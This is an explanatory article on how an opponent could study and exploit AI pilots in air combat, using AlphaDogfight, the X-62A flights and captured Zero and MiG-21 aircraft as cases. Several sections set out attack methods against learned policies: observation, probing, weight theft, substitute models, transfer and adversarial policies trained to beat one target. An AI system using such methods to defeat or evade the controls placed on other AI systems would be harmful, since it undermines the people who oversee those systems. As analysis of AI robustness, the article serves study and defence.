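# How adversaries could identify, test and counter an AI pilot in air combat

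## AI pilots and what an opponent wants to know

An AI pilot is a trained program that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres or tactics in combat, with or without human supervision. NASA's Adaptive Manoeuvring Logic program flew simulated dogfights in the 1970s, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026). Engineers used to write the tactics themselves. Now they more often build a simulator and a scoring rule, and the program learns its tactics through practice.

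Air forces study the pilots they expect to fight. Studying an AI pilot could be more useful, because one program can fly every aircraft in a fleet and its tendencies stay the same until someone changes it. An opponent who found one reliable weakness might be able to use it against any of those aircraft. Such weaknesses depend largely on how developers build the program.

### How developers train an AI pilot

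AI pilots do most of their learning in simulation, where a crash does no damage. According to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab trains its AI agents over millions of simulated flight hours and has since let them fly a real Gripen E fighter.

Training produces a policy, the learned rule that turns what the AI pilot senses into what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes how such a network takes in sensed quantities and outputs actions, with adjustable numbers called weights determining which inputs lead to which actions. In older methods, a programmer writes a rule such as "if an enemy is in pursuit and close, swerve", and anyone who gets hold of the rule can read it. A network's reasons are only implicit in its weights,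 so even its makers mostly have to run it to find out what it does.

Developers set the weights by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that raise a score become more likely. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, acts, and collects a reward, which may be negative. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, usually counting later rewards for less:

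r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and the program acts once a second, a kill 100 seconds away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one. A lower γ produces a policy that favours quick shots over patient positioning.

Wins and losses come too rarely to teach an untrained AI pilot much, so developers often add small rewards along the way, a technique that Gorton and colleagues describe as reward shaping. These rewards can affect how the trained AI pilot flies. For example, a developer might give points for keeping the nose towards the enemy. After millions of fights under that rule, the AI pilot may tend to turn away too late, and an opponent who knew the rule could guess this before seeing it fly.

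The program also needs opponents to train against. Developers can start with easy ones and bring in harder ones, and they can have the program fight copies of itself, which is known as self-play. Pierron and Lahire explain that in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, and nobody has to write a good opponent by hand. But copies tend to fight alike, and the program gets no practice against a tactic that none of them tries. Developers can mix in older versions, scripted opponents and programs from other teams, but they can't include tactics that an enemy hasn't developed yet.

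When training ends, developers freeze the policy so that its weights no longer change. They then load it onto aircraft. The advantage of freezing is that the policy that flies is the one that passed the tests. It also means that the AI pilot learns nothing from a defeat until developers train and install a new version.

### A simple engagement

In an invented example, an aircraft with an AI pilot and a single enemy fighter approach each other head-on, 60 kilometres apart. They are fighting beyond visual range, which means using radar and missiles before the pilots could see each other. Every second, the policy receives a short list of numbers: the enemy's distance, direction, height and closing speed, the fuel and missiles remaining, and whether a warning receiver has picked up an enemy radar locking on. It returns a probability for each of four actions: keep closing, fire, turn away or climb.

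At 60 kilometres, the policy assigns a 90 per cent probability to closing. At 40 kilometres, with the warning receiver silent, it assigns 80 per cent to firing. Once the aircraft has fired its missile and the receiver sounds, the policy assigns 95 per cent to turning away. A simpler controller then converts "turn away" into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. Pierron and Lahire call this layered arrangement hierarchical control. Alternatively, the network can issue the low-level commands itself.

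Suppose the enemy does something that rarely came up in training: it turns away at 45 kilometres, waits, comes back, and does it again. The network still returns four probabilities, because it produces an answer for any input, but little in its training made this answer likely to be good. The policy might fire each time at a target that is already leaving, until it has no missiles left. If that happened reliably, the enemy would have an exploit, which is a way of acting that reliably causes a particular policy to make a damaging mistake.

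How reliably an opponent could exploit an AI pilot's mistakes depends partly on how the pilot was designed. Some training methods produce a policy that always chooses the same action for the same input, while others, including the widely used Soft Actor-Critic, keep some randomness. Randomness makes the AI pilot's exact behaviour harder to predict, but it gives little protection when the policy has a 95 per cent chance of choosing the wrong action.

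Two of the open problems that Pierron and Lahire list suggest where real policies are likely to be weak. One is transferring a policy from the simulator to an actual aircraft, whose sensors and handling never quite match the model. The other is robustness when the two sides have unequal forces. An enemy chooses its own numbers and equipment, so it can influence whether the fight resembles the training.

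### Many aircraft, one policy

A shared policy is one policy copied to many aircraft, so they all have the same skills and flaws. The number of aircraft could be large. The US Air Force wants at least 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay* (Rogoway, 2026). CCAs are uncrewed aircraft meant to fight alongside crewed fighters.

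The best-known argument about identical systems predates these aircraft. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that if a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own has a hidden flaw, every other weapon of the same type probably has it too, so a military could see large numbers of them fail at once. A person can also make a terrible mistake, but thousands of people across a front are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same one in the same way. Scharre treats that variety as a form of resilience that a force loses when it gives the decision to copies of one machine.

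Part of Scharre's evidence comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one case the system misidentified a Tornado jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the electronic check that should have marked the jet as friendly failed. A day later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the radar. Human crews could stop their batteries after each mistake. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have kept repeating the Tornado error wherever the same conditions arose. The Patriot ran on engineered software rather than a learned policy, and nobody was trying to trigger the fault, so the case supports only the narrower point that identical equipment will misread the same conditions in the same way at every site.

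Scharre also considers opponents who trigger faults on purpose, and calls it "behavioral hacking" when they do so by exploiting a system's predictable behaviour, without breaking into it. The example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held the trader's conduct partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. Researchers still dispute the causes, so the crash is only a possible case of behavioral hacking. The method is also much easier to use in markets, because a trader can test a rival's program all day with small orders, whereas an air force may meet an enemy's AI pilot only a few times before it has to use what it has learned.

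The argument needs some qualification for air combat. Scharre mainly feared mass fratricide, in which weapons attack their own side. A flaw in an AI pilot may be much less serious, such as a poor turn or a wasted missile. Requiring a human to approve each shot makes the worst outcomes less likely, though it does little about bad flying. Copies of a policy also don't behave identically in a real fight, because each aircraft has its own position and sensor readings. They respond alike only when their inputs are alike, and an enemy would have to arrange that. Human squadrons are also less varied than the argument implies, because pilots go to the same schools and learn the same tactics.

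Even so, the difference seems real. A pilot who survives a surprise can describe it at the debriefing, and the squadron may fly differently the next morning. A frozen policy keeps making the same mistake until developers notice it, retrain the policy and reload it. Every aircraft then has the fix, which is more than a briefing can achieve with pilots. A later section discusses how many aircraft an enemy can catch before the update.

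### What the opponent is after

An opponent would first want to know which situations an AI pilot handles badly, and so would its owner. Scharre writes that keeping a system under control requires being able to predict its behaviour, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to step in when it does. But Scharre also points out that a complex system has too many possible interactions to test them all. An enemy may therefore come across a failure that the owner has never seen.

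The opponent also needs to know how consistently the AI pilot responds and which version of its software is flying. A weakness that appears one time in twenty is of little use. Knowledge of a policy goes out of date when the owner replaces it, and two versions can look the same from outside until they act differently.

An opponent can get this information in four ways. *Observation* means recording tests, exercises or fights that the opponent did not arrange. It is the least provocative method, but it shows only the situations that occur, and an observer can track the aircraft's turn without knowing which sensor readings led to it. *Capture* means recovering an aircraft or its wreckage, which may still contain the sensors and computer, and perhaps the weights. *Theft* means taking files from the developer, a supplier or the air force, through a network intrusion or an insider. The files might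 include the policy itself, the simulator, the scoring rule or the owner's test reports, and the owner may not notice the theft. *Probing* means provoking a system in order to record how it responds. It lets the opponent choose the situation, but the owner is also watching and may work out what the opponent wants to learn.

The opponent's next steps depend on its access to the model. With white-box access, it has the model's weights, so it can run the policy in its own simulator as often as it likes and calculate which changes in the input would shift the output. With black-box access, it cannot see the model or its design and can only work from the behaviour it can observe from outside. Some researchers also use "black-box" for an attacker who can query a model without limit but cannot see inside it. An air force can rarely query an enemy aircraft's model that freely. Observation and probing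 give the opponent only black-box access, but capture or theft can give it white-box access if it obtains the weights.

An opponent without the weights can build a substitute model that imitates the target and use it to develop and rehearse attacks. These attacks are useful only if they transfer, meaning that attacks developed on one model also work against another. An opponent who steals the target model faces the same problem if the owner updates the original, because the stolen copy is then a substitute for the new version and may or may not be a good one.

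An opponent that has the real policy or a substitute can search for weaknesses automatically by training an adversarial policy, a program meant to beat one particular target rather than to fight well in general. This training also uses reinforcement learning, but the target's weights stay fixed while the attacker's change. The adversarial policy may lose to an ordinary pilot and still be useful if it exposes a mistake that the target makes every time.

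### How far AI pilots have come

As of December 2026, AI pilots have flown full-size fighters many times, but only in tests. In July DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified standard F-16 with a human aboard who could take back control by flipping a switch. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April an AI agent flying the experimental X-62A intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times. Saab's agents have controlled the Gripen E in trial engagements beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that CCAs have flown in formation and practised tactics at such ranges. However, autonomy software of this kind can mix learned parts with hand-written rules. In late November one of these aircraft fired a missile at a digital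 target over the Mojave Desert. DARPA's program manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in real war and how far to trust it there. There is no known public record of an opponent exploiting a learned AI pilot in air-to-air fighting. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, since both the victim and the attacker would have good reason to keep it secret.

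## Watching an AI pilot fly: AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

The public knows how AI pilots fight mainly from a few flight-test programmes and one contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA ran the trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether a program could learn close-range air combat. The organisers broadcast the final, and one team later published the design of its program, so anyone can compare how the program flew with how it was designed. This is rarely possible with military aircraft.

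### The contest

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the organisers' side. DARPA chose eight teams, from the large defence company Lockheed Martin to small firms such as Heron Systems. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, and each team supplied a program to fly an F-16 in one-on-one fights. At the finals in August 2020, the programs fought the laboratory's own agents on the first day and each other on the second. The best four then met in a knockout, and the winner fought a human pilot. The recording had more than 440,000 views on YouTube by the time DeMay and colleagues wrote the paper.

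The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the damage per second at a distance of d feet as

(3000 − d) / 2500

A shot at 500 feet therefore did damage two and a half times as fast as one at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost the fight when its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor pilots call the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

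The simulator gave each program its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. Real sensors are noisy and sometimes lose the target, and none can measure how much more damage an enemy can take. The human pilot saw the same kind of information in a virtual-reality headset, but according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020), the display could only partly reproduce what the programs received. The contest is therefore better evidence of how a learned policy manoeuvres and aims when it has its opponent's exact position than of how it copes without it.

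Heron's program, Falco, beat Lockheed Martin's 16 kills to 4 in the knockout final. It then beat the human pilot 5–0. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, had graduated from the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

### A habit that everyone could see

At the start of each fight, Falco turned towards its opponent, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In the finals it killed other programs 213 times and died 16 times. The habit was obvious without special equipment, and Banger, who had watched the earlier fights, arrived with evasive manoeuvres meant to counter it.

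Knowing about the habit helped very little. Falco won the first four fights quickly, doing most of its damage as the two aircraft first passed each other. "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life," Banger said during the match (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). A predictable attack is a weakness only if the opponent can counter it, and Falco aimed so accurately that Banger had trouble doing so.

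The human pilot also had a habit from training, where US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gun shots at angles too close to head-on. The simulator didn't enforce those limits. In Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Banger said that keeping to the rules shapes how pilots fly, and that the AI would exploit a pilot's reluctance to take such positions. Falco's way of fighting worked well against someone who had spent years avoiding near-collisions, though nobody had taught it to look for that habit.

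Banger changed tactics in the fifth fight and lasted longer. DeMay and colleagues attribute this to aggressive manoeuvring out of the plane of the fight. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* describes hard turns that opened up some distance, and Aviation Week describes an attempt to take the fight down to the hard deck. For a few seconds Falco couldn't point its gun low enough to shoot. Then it got behind Banger and won again, and Banger never hit it during the match. The three descriptions are compatible, but an analyst would have to choose between them to explain why the fifth fight went better. The fights also began at different altitudes, so the tactics were not the only thing that had changed. One longer fight is very little evidence, and a later section works out how many repetitions an opponent would need.

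Banger's attempt to fly low may have been aimed at a real weakness. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that in earlier trials Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of the situations where they were defending. Heron made eliminating these crashes its main goal for the finals. Bell thought Banger was trying to exploit the old fault in the last fight. If so, the tactic made sense against a program that Heron had since replaced. The rules barred the programs from learning during the finals, so Banger could adapt and Falco could not, but Heron had corrected the fault before the first fight.

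### Three policies in one aircraft

Spectators could only guess at the reasons for what they saw Falco do. Lockheed Martin's program, PHANG-MAN, is more informative because Pope and colleagues published its design. PHANG-MAN finished second and also beat the human pilot 5–0 in a separate match.

PHANG-MAN contains three separately trained policies, each of which can fly the whole fight. A fourth policy, the selector, chooses ten times a second which of them controls the aircraft. The developers froze those three before training the selector, so it learned only when to use each one.

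What separates the three is mostly the reward that each received in training:

- *Control Zone* earned reward for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it from there, a position from which the opponent can do little to escape. It lost reward for letting the opponent do the same, and for rushing in so close from behind that it might overshoot.
- *Aggressive Shooter* earned reward for pointing its nose at the opponent from any direction, including head-on. The weight on a shot doubled from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, so the policy learned to go for close shots that do a lot of damage, even when they left it open to a counter-attack.
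- *Conservative Shooter* could also attack from any direction, but its weight stayed at 3 at every distance. It learned to hold a scoring position, even if each shot did little damage. It also dodged distant shots as hard as close ones, which made it the more energetic evader of the two shooters.

Someone watching enough recordings could probably sort the program's flying into styles like these without knowing that three policies existed, and might also learn when it tended to switch between them. But Pope and colleagues found that the selector used the three policies in very different proportions against an aircraft moving randomly and against a copy of PHANG-MAN. An observer who had only seen the program beat weak opponents would have had a poor idea of how it fought strong ones.

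One habit hurt PHANG-MAN badly in the final against Falco. As the two aircraft flew at each other, it seemed to break off its attack at about 800 feet to set up a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more shots overall, but from further away, so each did less damage on average. In most of the fights PHANG-MAN didn't survive the first exchange, though Falco often finished that exchange with little health left.

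Pope and colleagues suspect that two of their own training choices were the cause. While training the two shooters, they multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to get more practice at shooting and being shot at. An early hit rarely settled those fights, so there was less reason to press an attack. They also left the opponent's health out of the program's inputs, so it couldn't tell when one more second of firing would have won. An analyst with access to the published rewards might instead blame Control Zone's penalty for getting closer than 800 feet, but that penalty applies when PHANG-MAN is behind its opponent, and these aircraft were nose to nose.

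Bell, who was on the other team, gave Aviation Week another explanation. Falco issued commands about 10 times a second, whereas many rivals seemed to issue 50, and Heron had trained it to fly smoothly. Bell said that when the two aircraft were nose-on, Lockheed's drifted out of line for fractions of a second and Falco's did not. Both explanations may be right. But if the two teams explain the same 20 fights differently, a foreign air force watching from a distance should not be very confident in its own explanation.

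### From manoeuvres to a policy

If an AI pilot breaks off at 800 feet every time, an opponent can plan around that without knowing why it does so. The reason matters when the opponent wants to predict what the AI pilot will do in a situation the opponent hasn't yet observed.

The invented AI pilot from the previous section turned away once it had fired and its warning receiver had picked up an enemy radar locking on. Suppose an observer tracks ten of its fights and sees it turn away at about 38 kilometres each time. If the enemy's radar also locked on at about that distance each time, the recordings fit both "turn at 38 kilometres" and "turn when a radar locks on". They would also fit a human controller giving the order by radio. Each explanation implies different behaviour when an enemy approaches with its radar switched off, but ten more fights of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.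 The observer needs a fight in which the radar locks on at a different distance or not at all, and must either provoke one or wait for one to happen.

The observer also has to know that it is watching the same policy throughout. Pope and colleagues built 13 versions of PHANG-MAN, two of which differed only in whether one of the shooters had trained for five days or six. Over 300 test fights, one won 185 and lost 69, while the other won 191 and lost 57. An observer couldn't tell those two apart from a handful of fights. That often wouldn't matter, since the two fly almost alike, but an exploit that depends on a precise mistake might work on only one.

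Even an exact copy of an AI pilot may not repeat a particular fight. When Lockheed Martin's team ran identical networks with identical inputs on different graphics processors, the outputs differed by about a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The program acted 50 times a second and the differences built up, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Conditions in real flight vary much more than this, so an opponent would do better to look for a tendency that persists despite small disturbances than to rely on an exact sequence of moves.

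Lockheed Martin also prepared for its rivals by imitating them. Some of the 30 opponents that PHANG-MAN trained against were meant to behave like other teams' programs, and the company chose its final version by testing candidates against three opponents that resembled earlier versions of competitors' programs. The chosen version won 64, 62 and 65 out of 100 fights against those three, but only 4 of 20 against Falco. Falco may simply have been the better program, and the starting positions were different, so the imitations weren't necessarily bad. Still, the result shows that a good score against an imitation of a rival's earlier program guarantees little about fights against the current one.

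### Strong in one scenario, weak in another

AlphaDogfight's finals tested a narrow kind of fight. The US Air Force had broader trials under way at about the same time, because it wanted AI opponents for training its pilots. Trainees learn to game ordinary computer opponents, which follow a script. Aptima, the company that led the research, put seven AI pilots through more than 70 simulated scenarios that varied the aircraft's positions, weapons and fuel. It scored them on 11 measures, including kills against losses, friendly fire, and the time they spent within range of an opponent's weapons. Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the 'best of' AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training* summarises the results, which Freeman, Watz and Bennett presented at a NATO symposium in 2020.

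Each AI pilot did well in some scenarios and badly in others, and none was best in all of them. Even within a scenario, the same agent could handle some tactics well and others poorly. Aptima calls the variation huge, though its summary doesn't give individual agents' scores. The researchers proposed making use of this variation with a kind of library that would pick the best agent for each lesson, such as the one that most often shot down opponents who turned away when low on fuel.

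An enemy would want the same library, but would use it to pick the situation in which a given agent did worst. The trials suggest that such situations exist, at least for AI pilots of that generation, and that finding them takes a lot of work. Aptima could set up any scenario it liked and had a testbed designed to record the data behind each agent's tactical decisions. A foreign observer sees only the scenarios the owner chooses to fly in view of the observer's radars, and an air force that knows where its AI pilot is weak has good reason to rehearse those cases in a simulator instead.

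### An opponent that kept learning

Chinese pilots have also practised against AI opponents in simulators. According to OODA Loop's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights*, the military newspaper PLA Daily reported in 2021 that Fang Guoyu, a flight team leader and ace, found the AI fairly easy to beat early in the training. The AI got better with every round and eventually shot Fang down using Fang's own tactics.

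This is weak evidence of how good the program was, because outsiders have only the story in an official newspaper, which gave no specifics about the simulator. It isn't clear whether the program updated itself after each fight or engineers retrained it between sessions. But the pattern is plausible, since a program that trains on fights with a particular pilot will tend to pick up the tactics that beat it, and perhaps whatever works for that pilot.

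Banger faced a program that stayed fixed for the whole match and ran out of fights before finding an answer, whereas Fang had a trick that worked at the start but lost it by using it repeatedly. An enemy that tests a trick on a real AI pilot runs the same risk if the aircraft sends home a recording, because the owner can add the trick to the next round of training.

### The X-62A dogfights

DARPA moved from simulators to a real jet in December 2022. The X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, made 21 test flights with AI agents by September 2023. That month, it spent two weeks in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the X-62A began with defensive flying, to build confidence in its safety, then moved on to attacking. The two aircraft flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet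 of each other, sometimes nose to nose. Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never had to take over.

Officials withheld the ratio of wins to losses for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). They did say that gaps remained between simulated and real tests, and that the agents sometimes behaved in ways they didn't expect, but gave no examples. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024. He said afterward that the AI had been about equal to a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and would have done better against a less experienced one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'*.

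A foreign radar or satellite that could follow these flights might have recorded the aircraft's turns, speeds and distances. The tracks would have been hard to interpret, mainly because the crew could switch between versions of the same agent in flight, from one fight to the next. During Kendall's flight alone, three versions flew in 10 or 12 set-ups, or about four each. An observer who treated the whole flight as the work of one AI pilot would have averaged the behavior of all three. Kendall's description of an "even fight" has the same problem, because one version could have done much better than the others.

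Human commands would have been just as hard to see. Kendall decided when the AI took control in each set-up by pressing a button on the stick. A ground observer would have had no direct sign of when he did this and could easily have mistaken a human's opening turn for the AI's.

Falco passed within 100 feet of its opponents because nothing in the simulator stopped it, but the agents in the X-62A had to follow the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. Valpiani, then a colonel in charge of the Air Force's test pilot school, told reporters that trust in the agents meant achieving the aims of the dogfight while following those rules. An enemy who saw the X-62A keep its distance would learn how it behaves under peacetime limits. The Air Force could loosen those limits in a war, and the agent might then fly differently.

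### Infrared intercepts and fights at long range

According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights within visual range had become routine for AI-enabled systems by September 2026, and combat beyond visual range was the next step. At that distance the AI pilot depends entirely on its sensors and on data from other aircraft, so the information it acts on matters more.

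The X-62A's 27 intercepts of a T-38 in April were a step in that direction. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the eight flights used a Legion pod, which finds and tracks other aircraft by their heat. The pod passed its data to the AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position. As Ryan notes, Lockheed Martin said that earlier autonomy tests had relied more on simulated target data. These flights are therefore better evidence than AlphaDogfight of what an AI pilot can do with a real sensor, although intercepting a training jet is much easier than fighting an enemy that shoots back.

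The T-38's crew could have recorded how the X-62A approached, but not what the pod was reporting. An infrared sensor emits no signal, so it does not trigger a target's radar warning receiver. If the X-62A had hesitated during an approach, an observer could not have told whether the pod had lost the target or the policy had commanded the delay. Safety software could also cause a delay. In a parallel set of tests, engineers loaded another company's agent into the X-62A and evaluated rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. An enemy might mistake one of those limits for a habit of the policy, and the operators could change the limit without retraining the agent. Adding a new radar, as planned, would also make any conclusions from the infrared flights less reliable.

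Saab's trials with the Gripen E came closer to real long-range combat because they used an operational type of fighter in combat scenarios. Halldale reported the flights in November 2026 but gave no win record or number of fights. Saab said it was already flying the agents in a wider range of scenarios.

An observer of such a fight could record the aircraft's path, its radar transmissions and perhaps the moment of a simulated shot, if it came with a radio call. These reflect a few important decisions, such as when to fire and when to turn away, so each fight gives the observer less to study than a dogfight with its many turns. The observer also may not know whether the pilot or the AI made those decisions. Saab describes a family of AI agents that can either advise a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones. A Gripen whose pilot follows the AI's advice may look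 the same from outside as one the AI is flying, and if the pilot ignores the advice, the observer learns nothing about the AI.

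## Studying captured machines: from the Akutan Zero to Russia's autonomous drones

Much of what is inside an aircraft can only be guessed at from a distance, so air forces have gone to great trouble to obtain enemy aircraft, take them apart and fly them. Those tests showed what an aircraft could do, but not how the enemy's pilots would fly it. An AI pilot is software on the aircraft's own computer, so an opponent that recovers the computer may also get the pilot.

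### The Akutan Zero

In early 1942 the Mitsubishi Zero outflew almost every Allied fighter it met. On 4 June, during a Japanese raid on the American base at Dutch Harbor, Alaska, ground fire cut an oil line in a Zero flown by Petty Officer Tadayoshi Koga. Koga tried to land on Akutan Island, but the grass hid a bog. The wheels dug in, the aircraft flipped onto its back, and Koga died. According to Invention & Technology's *Koga's Zero*, the two pilots flying with him had a duty to destroy the aircraft if he was dead, but they couldn't tell whether he was, and they couldn't bring themselves to fire on a friend. Japanese records have not confirmed that such an order existed.

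An American patrol plane spotted the wreck on 10 July. Navy crews dragged it to a barge, shipped it to San Diego and repaired it behind a twelve-foot stockade. Lieutenant Commander Eddie Sanders then flew it 24 times between 20 September and 15 October.

The Zero turned superbly at low speed, but its ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll an aircraft, stiffened badly at higher speeds. In his September 1942 report, as transcribed in the online forum thread *Corsair vs Zero*, Sanders described them as still fair at 200 to 210 knots and practically frozen at 230 to 250. Interviewed 46 years later, he gave a rougher figure, remembering that they froze up above 200 knots. The Zero also rolled more slowly to the right than to the left. In one low-speed test it took 1.35 seconds to roll right through an angle that took 1.1 seconds to the left, though Sanders had to estimate the angle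 because an instrument wasn't working. The engine also cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply, because its carburettor used a float to regulate the fuel.

Sanders used these faults to work out how a pilot could escape a Zero close behind. The pilot should push over into a steep dive, which would stop the Zero's engine if it followed, and then roll hard to the right at about 200 knots. Sanders recalled that the Navy radioed this advice to the fleet after the first test flight and heard back that it worked.

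Kenneth Walsh, a Marine pilot, used the manoeuvre on 1 April 1943, when a Zero got behind his Corsair near the Solomon Islands. He dived, built up speed and rolled right, and the Zero's tracer rounds passed beneath him. Walsh later said that without the briefing he would more likely have rolled left, and the Zero would probably have followed. He later used the same escape several times.

The Navy and Army also flew the captured Zero against their own fighters and found that how useful its weaknesses were depended a good deal on the opposing aircraft. The twin-engined P-38F climbed slightly slower than the Zero to 5,000 feet, but above 20,000 feet it was better at everything except low-speed turns. The P-39D-1 climbed faster than the Zero at first but reached 25,000 feet about five minutes after it. The Navy's F4F Wildcat could dive only about as fast as the Zero, so its pilots had to rely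 more on protecting one another.

The Army sent its squadrons a ten-page summary in December 1942. *Never attempt to dog fight the Zero* (Ford, 2019) lists the summary's three rules: don't dogfight a Zero, don't manoeuvre with one below 300 miles per hour unless directly behind it, and don't follow one in a slow climb. The Army marked the document "Not to be taken into the air on combat missions", presumably so that the enemy wouldn't find a copy in a crashed American aircraft.

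All of this rested on one repaired aircraft. Sanders thought it was about 98 per cent representative of its model, but noticed vibration at 280 knots that might have been "peculiar to this plane". Even the Zero's top speed remains uncertain. Warbird Forum found that post-war publications give figures from 316 to 345 miles per hour, a range that runs from rather slow for a fighter by 1942 standards to competitive. The advice to pilots worked despite this uncertainty because it depended only on the Zero rolling badly at high speed.

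### How much the Zero mattered

Masatake Okumiya, a Japanese naval officer who was aboard Koga's carrier during the raid, later wrote that the loss of the aircraft was "no less serious" than the defeat at Midway. The historian John Lundstrom is much more sceptical of its importance. American naval pilots fought Zeros in the Coral Sea, at Midway and over Guadalcanal without the test reports, and they quickly told one another about the Zero's strengths and weaknesses.

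The best-known tactic against the Zero supports Lundstrom. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies* (2014) recounts how John Thach, a Navy squadron commander, spent an evening in 1941 moving matchsticks around a kitchen table to look for a formation that could hold off the fighter described in intelligence reports from China. In the resulting Thach Weave, two fighters or pairs of fighters repeatedly turn towards each other, so each can shoot at an enemy chasing the other. Thach used it at Midway in June 1942, more than three months before Sanders flew the captured Zero.

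But combat experience hadn't solved the whole problem. In an August 1942 interview, Thach called these tactics purely defensive and credited American successes to poor Japanese marksmanship, a few stupid mistakes by Japanese pilots, and good American shooting and teamwork. He still wanted a fighter that could outclimb and outrun the Zero.

The first Hellcat prototype flew on 26 June 1942, two weeks before anyone found the wreck of the Akutan Zero, so the Hellcat did not originate from tests of the captured plane. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Adding a ZERO to Navy Know-How Equals Victory* (2014) credits those tests with adjustments to the Corsair and the Hellcat, and some adjustments are possible.

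Frederick Trapnell, who also test-flew the Zero, remarked in October 1942 that it exactly matched the general impression that earlier intelligence had created. The capture therefore seems to have confirmed more than it revealed. That was still useful, because analysts in Washington had dismissed a 1940 warning about the Zero from China as "arrant nonsense", and they could not dismiss a captured aircraft in San Diego the same way. The tests also supplied details that were hard to learn in combat. Pilots might notice that Zeros rarely followed them in a fast dive, but they were much less likely to work out which way to roll at the bottom of it.

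An opponent might use a captured AI pilot in the same way, to answer questions left open by watching it fly. The invented AI pilot in the earlier examples turned away either at a fixed distance or when an enemy radar locked on, and an analyst couldn't tell which from recordings of its flights. With the policy on a test bench, the analyst could find out in an afternoon by changing one input at a time.

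### A borrowed MiG-21 and a squadron of enemy aircraft

In August 1966 Munir Redfa, an Iraqi Air Force captain, defected to Israel in a Soviet-built MiG-21, as F-106 Delta Dart's *Documents Declassified for Public View in March 2000* recounts. Israel later lent the aircraft to the United States for a secret test programme called HAVE DOUGHNUT. The loan ran from 23 January to 8 April 1968, according to Aviation Archives (2018). American pilots made 102 flights on 40 flying days, totalling 77 hours in the air. They used 33 flights for mock combat with the Air Force and 25 with the Navy. On other flights they measured how well radar and infrared sensors, including the heat-seeking heads of American missiles, could detect the MiG.

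The tests found faults in the equipment as well as in the handling. When the MiG's pilot tracked a target while pulling more than three times the force of gravity, the aiming mark drifted off the bottom of the windscreen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut*. The MiG also lost speed quickly in hard turns, but this made the turns tighter, and it could keep turning hard at lower speeds than comparable American fighters. An American pilot who stayed in a turning fight to exploit the lost speed could therefore help the MiG.

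The resulting advice varied by aircraft, as it had with the Zero. The Aviationist's *Declassified documents of MiG fighter jets testing activity at Area 51 available* (2013) reports that testers told F-104 pilots who were losing their advantage to leave by accelerating past Mach 0.98, just below the speed of sound, at under 15,000 feet. The F-4 accelerated and climbed away better than the MiG but couldn't match its initial turn. Pilots of the F-100, F-105 and F-111 were told to avoid manoeuvring against the MiG. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Have Doughnut-Tactical*, which compared the MiG with American aircraft, is dated 1 August 1969, nearly 16 months after the MiG was returned. The delay did little harm because the MiG-21 stayed in service and the features that mattered to the advice stayed largely the same.

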